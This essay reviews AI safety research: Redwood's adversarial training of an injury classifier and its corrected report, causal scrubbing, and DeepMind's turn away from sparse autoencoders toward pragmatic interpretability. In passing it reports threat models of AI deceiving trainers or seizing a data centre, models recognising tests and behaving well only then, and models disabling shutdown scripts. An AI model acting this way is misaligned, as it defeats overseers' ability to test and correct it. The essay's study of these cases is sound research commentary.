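The filter's results depended on its rejection threshold as well as its training. A filter that rejected every sentence would let no injuries through, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured how much filtering reduced quality. They asked contractors to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, where a 50% preference would mean no loss. They then used the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that the preference stayed above 48%. This was about 0.18% for the final classifier, so the system rejected any sentence whose estimated chance of containing an injury was above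 roughly one in 550.

At that setting, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, and readers hardly noticed. A story can continue in many ways, so the system can discard many good sentences and still find another. Filan pointed out that few moves win a game of Go, and Ziegler agreed that such a cautious filter would probably reduce performance much more on a task like that.

### What the training changed

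Redwood wanted to know how often the filter failed on ordinary stories and how hard it was to break on purpose. Ziegler loosely connected these questions to two ways an AI that behaved well only during training might later turn on people. It might wait for a clear sign that it was in real use, which is why performance on unusual inputs matters. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably never catch it. Filan suggested that it might also steer the world into an unfamiliar state and misbehave there. Ziegler replied that the steering would already be unacceptable behaviour, which supervisors would have to detect, but neither of his measurements covers it.

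To measure how often its classifier failed on ordinary passages, Redwood had people label 100,033 new ones, of which 2,447 described injuries. The classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two afterwards.

Those counts understate how often the whole system fails. If a battle scene leads to an injury nineteen times in twenty, the system may have to draw about twenty sentences before it accepts one, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. In a draft of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave more weight to such prompts. If $p(x)$ is the share of continuations of prompt $x$ that the classifier accepts, and $c$ is 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise, their estimate over the accepted sentences is

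$$\hat F=\frac{\sum c(x,y)/p(x)}{\sum 1/p(x)}.$$

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated failure rate of the whole system | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure without the tool | 20 | 44 |

The difference between the two failure rates is not meaningful, since both confidence intervals include zero and overlap almost entirely. The test was too small to detect even a large improvement. A classifier that misses an average of two injuries in a test of this size will miss none about 14% of the time by luck, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that adversarial training had helped.

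About 2.4% of the unfiltered generator's sentences contained an injury, and the system let far fewer through. But nearly all of that improvement came before any adversarial training, from an ordinary classifier with a very strict threshold, on a task where strictness had little downside.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to break. Contractors needed twice as long to break it with the tool and 2.2 times as long without it, though the plausible range for the second figure is 1.5 to 3.5. Ziegler and colleagues claim in the abstract of the conference proceedings version that the time without the tool tripled, which does not match the measurements in the paper. The final classifier also resisted most attacks designed for earlier versions, while attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that training had removed old weaknesses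 without creating many new ones.

But the doubling only raised the time a contractor needed to break the system from 13 minutes to 26. One contractor could still break it several times in a morning, so it was not reliable in the sense Redwood had in mind.

### The first report and the correction

In its first report on the project, in 2022, Redwood described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of an AI deceiving its trainers. It compared the $8 cost of finding a failure with the tool to the $10,000 cost of finding one by labelling random sentences. A commenter objected that the fair comparison was with contractors who deliberately looked for failures without the tool. Redwood agreed and later made that comparison, which produced the figures of 20 and 44 minutes. Ziegler had guessed early on that the tool made attacks about ten times faster,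 and an informal trial with a single contractor had suggested the same, but in the larger test the tool less than doubled the speed of attacks.

Another commenter asked whether "this whole thing" had worked. He had hoped robustness would rise by many orders of magnitude, until nobody could find a failure without help, and he was tempted to conclude that these techniques had not made the model substantially more robust. Ziegler replied that the team had made some real progress on defence but more on attack, and that 4,900 examples were not many for a model of that size. He guessed that someone without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure.

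After the report, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes with the tool to find an injury that the classifier missed. In the passage, a couple are quietly enjoying a garden when the next sentence begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by some nonsense about patrol vehicles. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

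Redwood then added a note to the first report saying that its tone had been "overly positive", and in September 2022 it published a much more sober account. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of failures in random samples, and clear-cut failures remained. The team regretted giving a misleading impression.

Redwood also reported that the final classifier had not properly learned even the examples it was trained on, which weakens the main positive result. At a threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of similar rewritten passages as harmless, though most of them contained injuries. The team suspected that much of the increase in attack time came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' rewrites and becoming more likely to flag it, without becoming more reliable on other passages.

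Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, returned to the subject with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026. They said that many people had complained about the first report and that Karnofsky's complaint was the most helpful. Shlegeris said he had felt pressure to project strength because Redwood was competing for staff with Anthropic, then a new company, and he now considers that a foolish reason. The pressure may explain the report's tone, but it does not affect the measurements, most of which were already in the first version of the paper.

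### Why failures should require competence

The September account gave three main explanations for the disappointing results. One was that contractors had mostly found borderline cases, because Redwood had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. In a typical example, a character mentions that something had looked easy the day before, and a reader has to infer from the previous sentences that she means slitting a throat. Training a classifier on hints like this is unlikely to make it much better at recognising exploding eyes. Redwood thought it should have rewarded contractors for the worst injuries they could get past the classifier.

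Redwood had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors who found a trick that worked could keep using it for a long time. With many small rounds of training, the classifier would have learned each trick sooner, and contractors would have had to look for new ones.

The explanation with the widest consequences was that the classifier could fail at the task simply because it did not understand a sentence. The final version missed two injuries in the large test, and both were ambiguous. One was a remark that a man "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, so he might have been hurt or drunk. A bigger model would make fewer mistakes like this because it would have better reading comprehension, but researchers would learn little about alignment from that improvement.

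The catastrophes Redwood worried about, such as an AI taking over the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false readings, require a long series of difficult steps to be carried out correctly. A stupid AI will almost never do this by accident. An AI clever enough to do it should also be clever enough to recognise it and refrain, so training it not to should in one respect be easier than teaching a small model every way a person can be hurt.

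To bring the story task closer to this, Redwood suggested counting only vivid descriptions of injuries as failures and training the story generator itself to avoid them, without a separate filter. Failing would then require some knowledge of how to describe injuries, so a model too weak to describe one vividly would almost never fail. Ziegler also wanted a safety margin. Researchers would define the real catastrophe narrowly but train the model to avoid a wider range of things around it. The project had used the wide definition for both training and evaluation, so it had graded the classifier on the most doubtful cases.

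Redwood said that one of its core reasons for optimism about alignment was that competent catastrophes are easy to avoid, because an AI with the right incentives would "just need to not do it". A reader asked what the right incentives were, which is the difficult part. An AI that wanted to deceive its trainers would also find it easy to hold back as long as it thought somebody might be testing it. Making failures depend on competence gives a cleaner experiment, but researchers still have to find the rare input on which the AI would stop holding back.

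For its next experiments, Redwood chose much simpler tasks that a program could check. The team wanted to find out which ways of searching for failures work best on language models, whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and how often a model needs updating. They also planned to look at relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker does not have to produce a complete input. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees a genuine Bitcoin ledger long enough to show that the year is 2030. Somebody who studied the model's internals might discover this but could not forge the ledger, so ordinary adversarial training would have no input to train on. Greenblatt worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training for a while, without working with any models, and later said that it "didn't go anywhere".

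### Did the experiment refute the method?

Redwood said in September 2022 that it had not established a negative result either, because poor choices in training could explain the outcome. The evidence it published supports this, since a small classifier that failed to learn its training examples can't show what adversarial training would do for a model that learned them.

Almost any failed experiment can be excused this way, however, and the excuse becomes less convincing if nobody runs a better one. Redwood did at least say exactly what a better experiment would look like. When a commenter asked why the project was over if the team already knew what to fix, Ziegler answered that they could learn faster on simple tasks. Redefining injury and retraining the generator would have meant starting almost from scratch anyway. The results led Redwood to drop the injury classifier, but it still called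 adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent rare catastrophes.

One commenter objected to the choice of task, arguing that future projects should penalise false alarms as well as misses, even if false alarms matter less in the long run. A classifier could then no longer look reliable just by using an extremely strict threshold, and failures would be common enough to measure. Ziegler agreed that this might have been wise, though the classifiers had also performed similarly to one another at looser thresholds. Another commenter asked why Redwood hadn't used automatic attacks, which alter a text while trying to preserve its meaning. Redwood had tried several and found them rather weak, and a person would still have had to check that each altered passage contained an injury.

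A third reader gave the passage about exploding eyes to GPT-3. It failed when he simply asked whether the text contained an injury, but did much better when he told it to go through the text step by step. The reply was that the passage had been built to fool one particular classifier, so a different model's success was unsurprising. The more important measure is how long it takes to find a failure in the new model using the same tools. The result still supports Redwood's complaint about its own task, since the failure disappeared with a more capable model.

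In 2023 a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum compared Redwood's output with its funding. It listed just over $21 million in grants, about a third for running a shared office called Constellation, and six research projects, including the injury classifier. The comparison is a little crude, because Redwood also trained people. Around 40 took its three-week machine-learning course in December 2021, and Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of them now work on AI safety. But he now agrees that the classifier project was "quite unimpactful", and said Redwood should have assumed its first attempt would be bad and begun with a one-month project.

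The problem Redwood chose has become more important to developers, but later researchers seem to have built little on its work. Anthropic, for example, has since trained "constitutional classifiers", which also screen a language model's inputs and outputs, to stop users from tricking the model into giving dangerous help. Ethan Perez, a researcher there, told Shlegeris that Redwood's paper had not had much influence on that work.

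Redwood began to change direction before it had the classifier results that later disappointed its leaders. All of its technical staff worked on the classifier for about the first six months, after which the team shrank to four. In late 2021 Redwood's leaders decided to put part of the organisation on a second agenda, interpretability, because they believed the classifier project had gone well. The disappointing results can therefore explain why Redwood ended the injury task, but not its earlier decision to take most of the staff off it.

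### Interpretability and causal scrubbing

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Anthropic had shared some unpublished work in this area with Redwood, and Christiano thought it a reasonable direction. Shlegeris also believed it would suit him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now considers that a poor reason, because the research turned out to need other skills more.

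Redwood's main contribution was causal scrubbing, a way to measure how good an explanation is. Suppose someone claims that one component of a language model only records whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If so, it should be possible to take that component's activations from "The dogs by the gate" and use them while the model is reading "The cars on the hill", without making its predictions worse. Causal scrubbing makes every such swap that the explanation says is harmless and measures the damage. One natural score compares the model's average prediction error $L$ after these swaps with its error when it runs normally and when the activations come from unrelated text:

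$$\text{score}=\frac{L_{\text{unrelated}}-L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{unrelated}}-L_{\text{normal}}}.$$

For example, if the model's error were 2.0 when run normally, 4.0 for unrelated text and 3.4 after the swaps, the explanation would account for 30% of the model's performance.

Redwood applied its method to published explanations of model behaviours. The scores were unimpressive, and Shlegeris remembers that this shook the team, who had thought some of these behaviours were well understood.

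Greenblatt had meanwhile tried to fully explain how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He picked the question because it accounts for a fairly large part of a model's errors, not because it looked easy. He rewrote the models as a sum of terms, starting with the effects of single words and then adding those of pairs and larger groups, and read a lot of web text to see what each term did. He found a long list of small rules. For example, a capital letter would shift the prediction a little, and another rule would partly cancel the shift. He could see no way to reproduce the whole list except by training another model. Redwood never published most of this work, so outsiders cannot check it. Greenblatt also warns that results from such small models may not fully carry over to large ones.

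His experience explains how the published explanations could seem better than their scores. A researcher who alters one mechanism and sees the output change has shown that the mechanism contributes to it. Unless she also measures how much it contributes, she may mistake one of many small mechanisms for the whole explanation.

By December 2022 Redwood was running another course, this time on interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris questioned whether the field deserved so much of Redwood's effort and became steadily more doubtful. He and Greenblatt also went through the uses they might have for interpretability. In nearly every case they saw an easier route that did not require a detailed explanation of the model.

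The team partly tested this in early 2023, in work on detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They began with elaborate methods based partly on causal scrubbing and found that simple ones did better. EleutherAI's researchers later had similar trouble beating simple detectors, and the Google DeepMind team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

Evidence played a larger part in this change than in the move away from the injury classifier. Before the decision, both Redwood's explanations and others published in the field had scored poorly. The low scores alone weren't enough to justify the change, since Redwood could have looked for better explanations. It also relied on the argument that most practical uses could do without full explanations. Shlegeris adds that ambitious interpretability didn't use what he now considers Redwood's real strength, which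 is working out what to do when time is short and a developer is careless.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also blame themselves. Greenblatt thinks they made many of their mistakes because they weren't very good researchers yet and had bad habits about when to give up on something. Shlegeris says Redwood should not have done interpretability. Neither concludes that studying a model's internals is useless. Greenblatt still wants ambitious work on decoding how future models reason, and worries that Redwood may have overcorrected towards projects that are easy to finish.

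Redwood has since concentrated on safeguards meant to work even if the model they guard against cannot be trusted. After the first paper on that approach, its leaders seriously considered closing the organisation and going to work at AI companies, but decided to keep it going.

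## Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Redwood gave up trying to explain models' internal computations in the winter of 2022–23. Later in 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported a method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), that seemed to make such explanations much easier. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units, and researchers hope each unit stands for one concept. In small language models, some units responded to things like DNA sequences or legal terms. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on SAEs.

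In 2025 the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority. It had compared SAEs with linear probes, one of the simplest tools in the field, on a task where it expected SAEs to have an advantage, and the probes performed better.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model turns every word or piece of a word into a list of a few thousand numbers called activations. Most activations respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't interpret them one at a time. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many activations. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little with each other if only a few concepts are present at once.

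Suppose a model has two activations and three concepts. French text adds a multiple of (1, 0), law adds a multiple of (−0.5, 0.87), and sport adds a multiple of (−0.5, −0.87). A French passage might give the activations (2, 0), and a legal contract (−1, 1.74). The first activation responds to all three concepts, and a value of −1 there could mean either law or sport.

An SAE tries to undo this packing. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero and each entry is the strength of one SAE unit. Its decoder has a direction for every unit. It multiplies each direction by the unit's strength and adds up the results to get $\hat x$, a reconstruction of the original activations. In the standard version, which *Latent Terms* (2026) applies to search models, training minimises

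$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the units, multiplied by $\lambda$. In the example, an SAE could describe (2, 0) as two parts French, with no error and a penalty of $2\lambda$. Three parts French, one part law and one part sport add up to the same activations, but the penalty is $5\lambda$. Training therefore favors the first description, which is the right one.

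SAEs are trained without concept labels. Researchers examine the text that activates a unit and work out what the unit might stand for, or ask a language model to do so. The training loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few units. It doesn't measure whether the units match concepts the model uses, and nobody has a list of those concepts to compare them with.

A linear probe requires more human labeling than a sparse autoencoder and detects only a property chosen in advance. Researchers collect activations from examples that have the property and examples that lack it. They fit one weight $w_i$ to each activation $x_i$, so that the sum $\sum_i w_i x_i+b$ is high for the first group and low for the second. This takes very little computing. A probe that uses all the activations is called dense.

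### What the team had invested by 2024

In its first progress update on this work, in early 2024, the Google DeepMind team said its main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. The team had used SAEs to break down some of Turner's steering vectors and found the results easy to interpret. It could sometimes build better steering vectors out of SAE units, but struggled in other cases. It had also tried to study SAEs on toy models, where the right answer is known, but found these models either too difficult to build or too simple to be informative.

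In the update, the team promised a paper on an improved design, which became the Gated SAE. The standard loss makes an SAE understate how strongly a concept is present. In the example above with $\lambda=0.2$, reporting 1.9 parts French instead of 2 raises the error by 0.01 but lowers the penalty by 0.02. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a unit is active and how active it is, and the penalty applies only to the first computation. A later design, JumpReLU, penalises the number of active units instead of their total strength. In August 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models.

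The team judged new SAE designs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active units. It later regretted this. Even the best SAEs left considerable error, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

### The harmful-intent test

The team hoped SAEs would eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception. If so, the team reasoned, SAEs should already make it possible to do something that simpler tools could not. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a useful task that they could score objectively, and chose detecting when a chatbot's user wants to do harm.

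They expected SAEs to do best on kinds of request that had not appeared in training. A classifier can learn coincidences in its particular training examples, though enough data mostly prevents this. It can also learn patterns that hold throughout the training data but nowhere else. If every harmful request in the training data is a command, for instance, the classifier may treat commands as harmful. A dense probe seemed likely to pick up such patterns because it can combine thousands of activations. A probe limited to a few SAE units, such as ones for danger or violence, would have less opportunity to do so.

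The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Smith and colleagues disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a chatbot to do what it should refuse. They also put alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the text's words, so that vocabulary alone would not reveal the correct label. They labelled each request by what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused.

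The researchers built the unfamiliar data from different request collections, jailbreaks, and harmless tasks. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds, and 3,850 unfamiliar examples. They read the activations at layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

The dense probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe's AUROC was 0.999, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

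The best probe on a single SAE unit could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 units fitted it and did well on familiar examples, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted they would do better.

Smith and colleagues then tested whether the SAEs' training data had put them at a disadvantage. The Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. The team trained new SAEs on real chats and also fine-tuned the old ones on them. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the performance gap with the dense probe.

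They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to see how much useful information the SAE had lost.

| | Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the dense probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when it uses the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop when it uses the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

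The loss is negligible on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the probe now ranks about one in twenty pairs of requests in the wrong order, instead of about one in a thousand. So the SAE fails to reconstruct some of the information about harmful intent in the activations, and that information matters mostly in new situations, where a safety monitor would need it.

### What the SAEs did find

In an early version of the experiment, one of the SAE units that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were commands. They also found other formatting differences, such as requests that ended in brackets, and removed them all before the final comparison.

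Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. If the SAE had not exposed the problem, the dense probe would presumably have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on unfamiliar data. The team thought it could have found the same flaws by simpler means given more time, but admitted it might never have noticed the missing questions without SAEs or reading through the data by hand.

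A reader raised a more basic objection. A probe trained on labelled examples of a human concept is close to the ideal tool for finding that concept, while an SAE is supposed to find the concepts the model itself uses. In the reader's hypothetical example, the model has a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which correlates at 0.98 with what people call harmful. An SAE that found this concept would correctly identify what the model uses but still score lower than the probe. The reader suggested testing instead whether SAE units could predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse.

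Smith and colleagues had considered something similar. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could fail the test. Or the model might have the right concepts, but current SAEs represent them badly or miss them. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly true. In hindsight, they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, which weakens the test as evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts. But the team also wanted to know whether SAEs were useful, and for that question it matters less why they did worse than linear probes.

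### The results that tipped the decision

Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They changed their research agenda because other studies had found similar results on different tasks.

The most thorough study was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They assembled 113 classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. They expected an SAE to do worse than other methods when there was plenty of clean data, so they concentrated on harder conditions: as few as two examples, one class much rarer than the other, up to half the examples mislabeled, or testing on a different kind of text.

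They measured how much SAE probes help someone who already has other tools. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the model's activations, picked the best on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the set and repeated the procedure. This gave no consistent improvement in any of the difficult conditions.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe being misled several times by good results that disappeared once they built a stronger baseline. When they looked only at the activations for the last word of each text, the SAE probes' win rate was 2.2%. It rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the baseline could too. An SAE unit also helped them notice mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. Checking which passages from a large body of text an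 ordinary probe scored highest, as Nanda suggested, exposed such problems too, though the SAE was more convenient.

Kantamneni and Engels also found that newer SAE designs were hardly better at these probing tasks than older ones, although the newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately. This was bad news for the team's work in 2024, because researchers had been optimising for reconstruction accuracy.

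Smith and colleagues cite negative results on two other uses of SAEs. Farrell, Lau and Conmy had tried using SAEs to make a model forget selected knowledge, and Wu and colleagues had found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

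These studies were not fully independent of the team. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the ICML paper and the DeepMind report, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the unlearning paper and the report. The shared authors don't make the results less credible, since researchers who had built SAEs had good reason to want them to do well. Kantamneni and Engels say this was true of them. But the overlap means that a few people with similar ideas about what makes a fair test chose several of the tasks.

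The team argued from these results that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find important tasks on which they beat simpler methods. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on which tasks people had tried. In nearly all the failures, a researcher already knew which concept to look for and had labelled examples of it. A commenter on the ICML work made this point by imagining a perfect SAE that had found every concept at one layer of a model. It might still lose to an ordinary classifier, which can combine many weak clues, if a task depended on dozens of concepts or on something the model computes at another layer. One of the researchers replied that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering unknown concepts, but that he had hoped SAEs would be useful more widely.

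Experimental evidence drove this change more clearly than it drove Turner's or Christiano's. The team had made a definite prediction, and the experiment contradicted it. General doubts about interpretability had existed for years without changing the team's agenda. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, for example, had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because of his doubts. However, the team had not said beforehand what result would make it stop. It had originally planned to keep the task as a benchmark for better SAEs if the experiment failed. So when it moved people to other work, it was also judging how much effort a moderately useful tool deserved.

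### What the team demoted and what it kept

Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were not useless and that some people should continue to work on them. But they doubted that SAEs would be a "game-changer" and suspected the field had invested too much in them. They wanted future work to explain and fix known defects instead of slightly improving reconstruction. They praised Matryoshka SAEs, which modestly change the training loss and seemed to reduce one such defect, in which a specific unit takes over part of a more general unit's function. They said they might return to SAEs if somebody made progress on the main problems. Meanwhile, they would study how models change during further training, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering.

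In December 2025 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a much larger collection of SAEs that covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and uses Matryoshka training. The collection also includes transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a model component's output from its input. Producing it meant storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. This large effort is consistent with the earlier announcement, because the team had stopped treating better SAEs as its main research goal but still thought that other researchers would benefit from having good ones.

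### Discovery at Anthropic

Researchers at Anthropic kept using SAEs and related methods, mainly to find things they hadn't known to look for. In one exercise, some of them trained a model to have a hidden goal, and SAEs helped others who didn't know the goal to discover it. DeepMind's researchers admire this work but note that the investigators had a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents used to implant the goal, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate search for those documents. Anthropic has also used cross-layer transcoders to trace the steps by which a model reaches an answer, and found signs that models plan ahead without being told to.

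Sam Marks of Anthropic defended SAEs in the comments on the DeepMind report. He thought many people had valued them as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan to list everything going on inside a model accurately enough to rule out anything dangerous. He agreed those people should now be disappointed. He had always expected less, and thought that if interpretability was going to be useful at all, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

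Marks saw most of the value of SAEs in cases where no labelled data can isolate the problem. His example is a classifier that should guess people's professions from short biographies but has learned to rely on gender, because gender and profession go together in all its training data. A researcher who can recognise the SAE units for gender can switch them off, even without any examples in which gender doesn't predict profession. Later work weakened this example by showing that deleting certain words from the biographies also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases, but did not affect the argument that SAEs could solve a kind of problem that few other methods could.

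One of the report's authors replied that SAEs are best seen as a clustering method. They can give a useful first impression of a model or dataset, but they often group things in unhelpful ways. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled examples will usually test it better. The two had nearly come to agree on what SAEs can do, and mostly disagreed about how often researchers will need to study something they have no examples of.

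### The pragmatic turn

By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda had given up hope of completely reverse-engineering models. He thought it might be enough to identify most of a model's concepts most of the time and use other safeguards to cover the rest. In December, his team applied the lesson it had drawn from SAEs to its whole research programme.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. It advises researchers who would rather explore to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then show that their findings can improve performance on some task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda presented Anthropic's tests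 of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example.

Anthropic had found that the model misbehaved in 0% of its standard alignment tests, an unexpected improvement. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector for recognising tests. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better. Subtracting the vector may also have made the model behave worse as a side effect, which would account for part of the 8%. DeepMind's team doubted this but said researchers should always check for it.

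The team sometimes found that it didn't need to look inside a model to explain its behaviour. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade Research, which also studies AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally still resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

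The reasons for this broader change were more mixed than the reasons for demoting SAEs. The team cited both evidence, in the form of disappointing results from trying to reverse-engineer models, and changes in circumstances. It said that models had become far more interesting to study, since they now showed behaviour that earlier ones had not, such as recognising tests, and that very capable AI might be only two to five years away. It denied that it needed to prove its worth to Google, and said it was free to do whatever work it thought best.

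### Critics of the pragmatic approach

Richard Ngo, who had criticised Turner's theorems years before, objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He thought that asking how each project will be useful steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. He wrote that much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up". A defender replied that most progress comes from small improvements and that many people sincerely believe such improvements can greatly reduce the risk.

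The team agreed with Ngo that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But it thought curiosity already attracts more researchers to such work than its value justifies. Hendrycks, in contrast, thought the change should have come much sooner. He thanked Nanda for explaining it publicly, since "most people pivot quietly", and said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

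*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), published a few days later, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He argued that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. He also argued that future AI will probably be very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that carries over.

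He also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a model by causal scrubbing, the method Redwood invented, and current explanations do badly enough on the strictest tests to leave plenty of room for measurable improvement. He reported that his team could explain simple behaviours with about six channels and neurons, whereas a 2022 explanation of a similarly complex behaviour used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. But his team had to train new models designed to be easy to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone can explain existing models this simply.

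A commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because an AI learns more detail about the world than any person could take in. Even a reliable answer to one question might require proof that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it. Settling for less than proof would be more realistic, but the commenter didn't see how that would differ from the pragmatic approach.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different criticism, that if interpretability methods must always compete with simple methods that ignore a model's internals, researchers will keep whatever wins and drop work that mainly increases understanding. That is a real danger when the scores measure only performance. DeepMind's team had tried to avoid it by counting both correct predictions about a model's behaviour and the hidden-goal exercise as suitable tests. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*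 argues that each of the two camps is right about something important but is also missing something.

### Do SAEs beat random directions?

The harmful-intent test left open whether SAEs find a model's real concepts but aren't useful for detection, or don't find them at all. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tried to answer this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by making artificial activations from concepts they had chosen.

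They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 units and the right number of active units. In the more realistic version, some directions appeared about once in 16 examples and others about once in 300,000. All four designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of their variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. If SAEs trained on real models have the same weakness, they will tend to miss rare concepts, possibly including some that matter most for safety.

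The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active units for each example, did much better, recovering 43% of the directions. When all the directions were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while the other three designs recovered almost none. So this failure depends heavily on the design, and the low figure doesn't apply to SAEs in general. Real concepts also occur together in ways that the artificial ones did not, though Korznikov and colleagues expect this to make the problem harder.

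They also trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions in which they kept part of the SAE at or near random values. If high scores on the usual tests show that an SAE has learned a model's concepts, the restricted versions should score much worse. In one version, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. That version scored nearly as well as a normal SAE on several standard tests, including one of how easily a language model could describe what each unit responds to.

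The directions in that version were only partly random. Training could move each one, as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction can move far enough within that limit to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any concept it needs to represent. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%. It also did worse on a test of editing one fact in a model without changing others, scoring about 0.6 compared with 0.73 for a normal SAE.

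But even the completely frozen version matched a normal SAE at classifying text with a single unit, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison. Among tens of thousands of units, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance, so a good score on this kind of test doesn't show that an SAE has learned the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues stress that they are criticising how people evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves.

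### Where SAEs have won since

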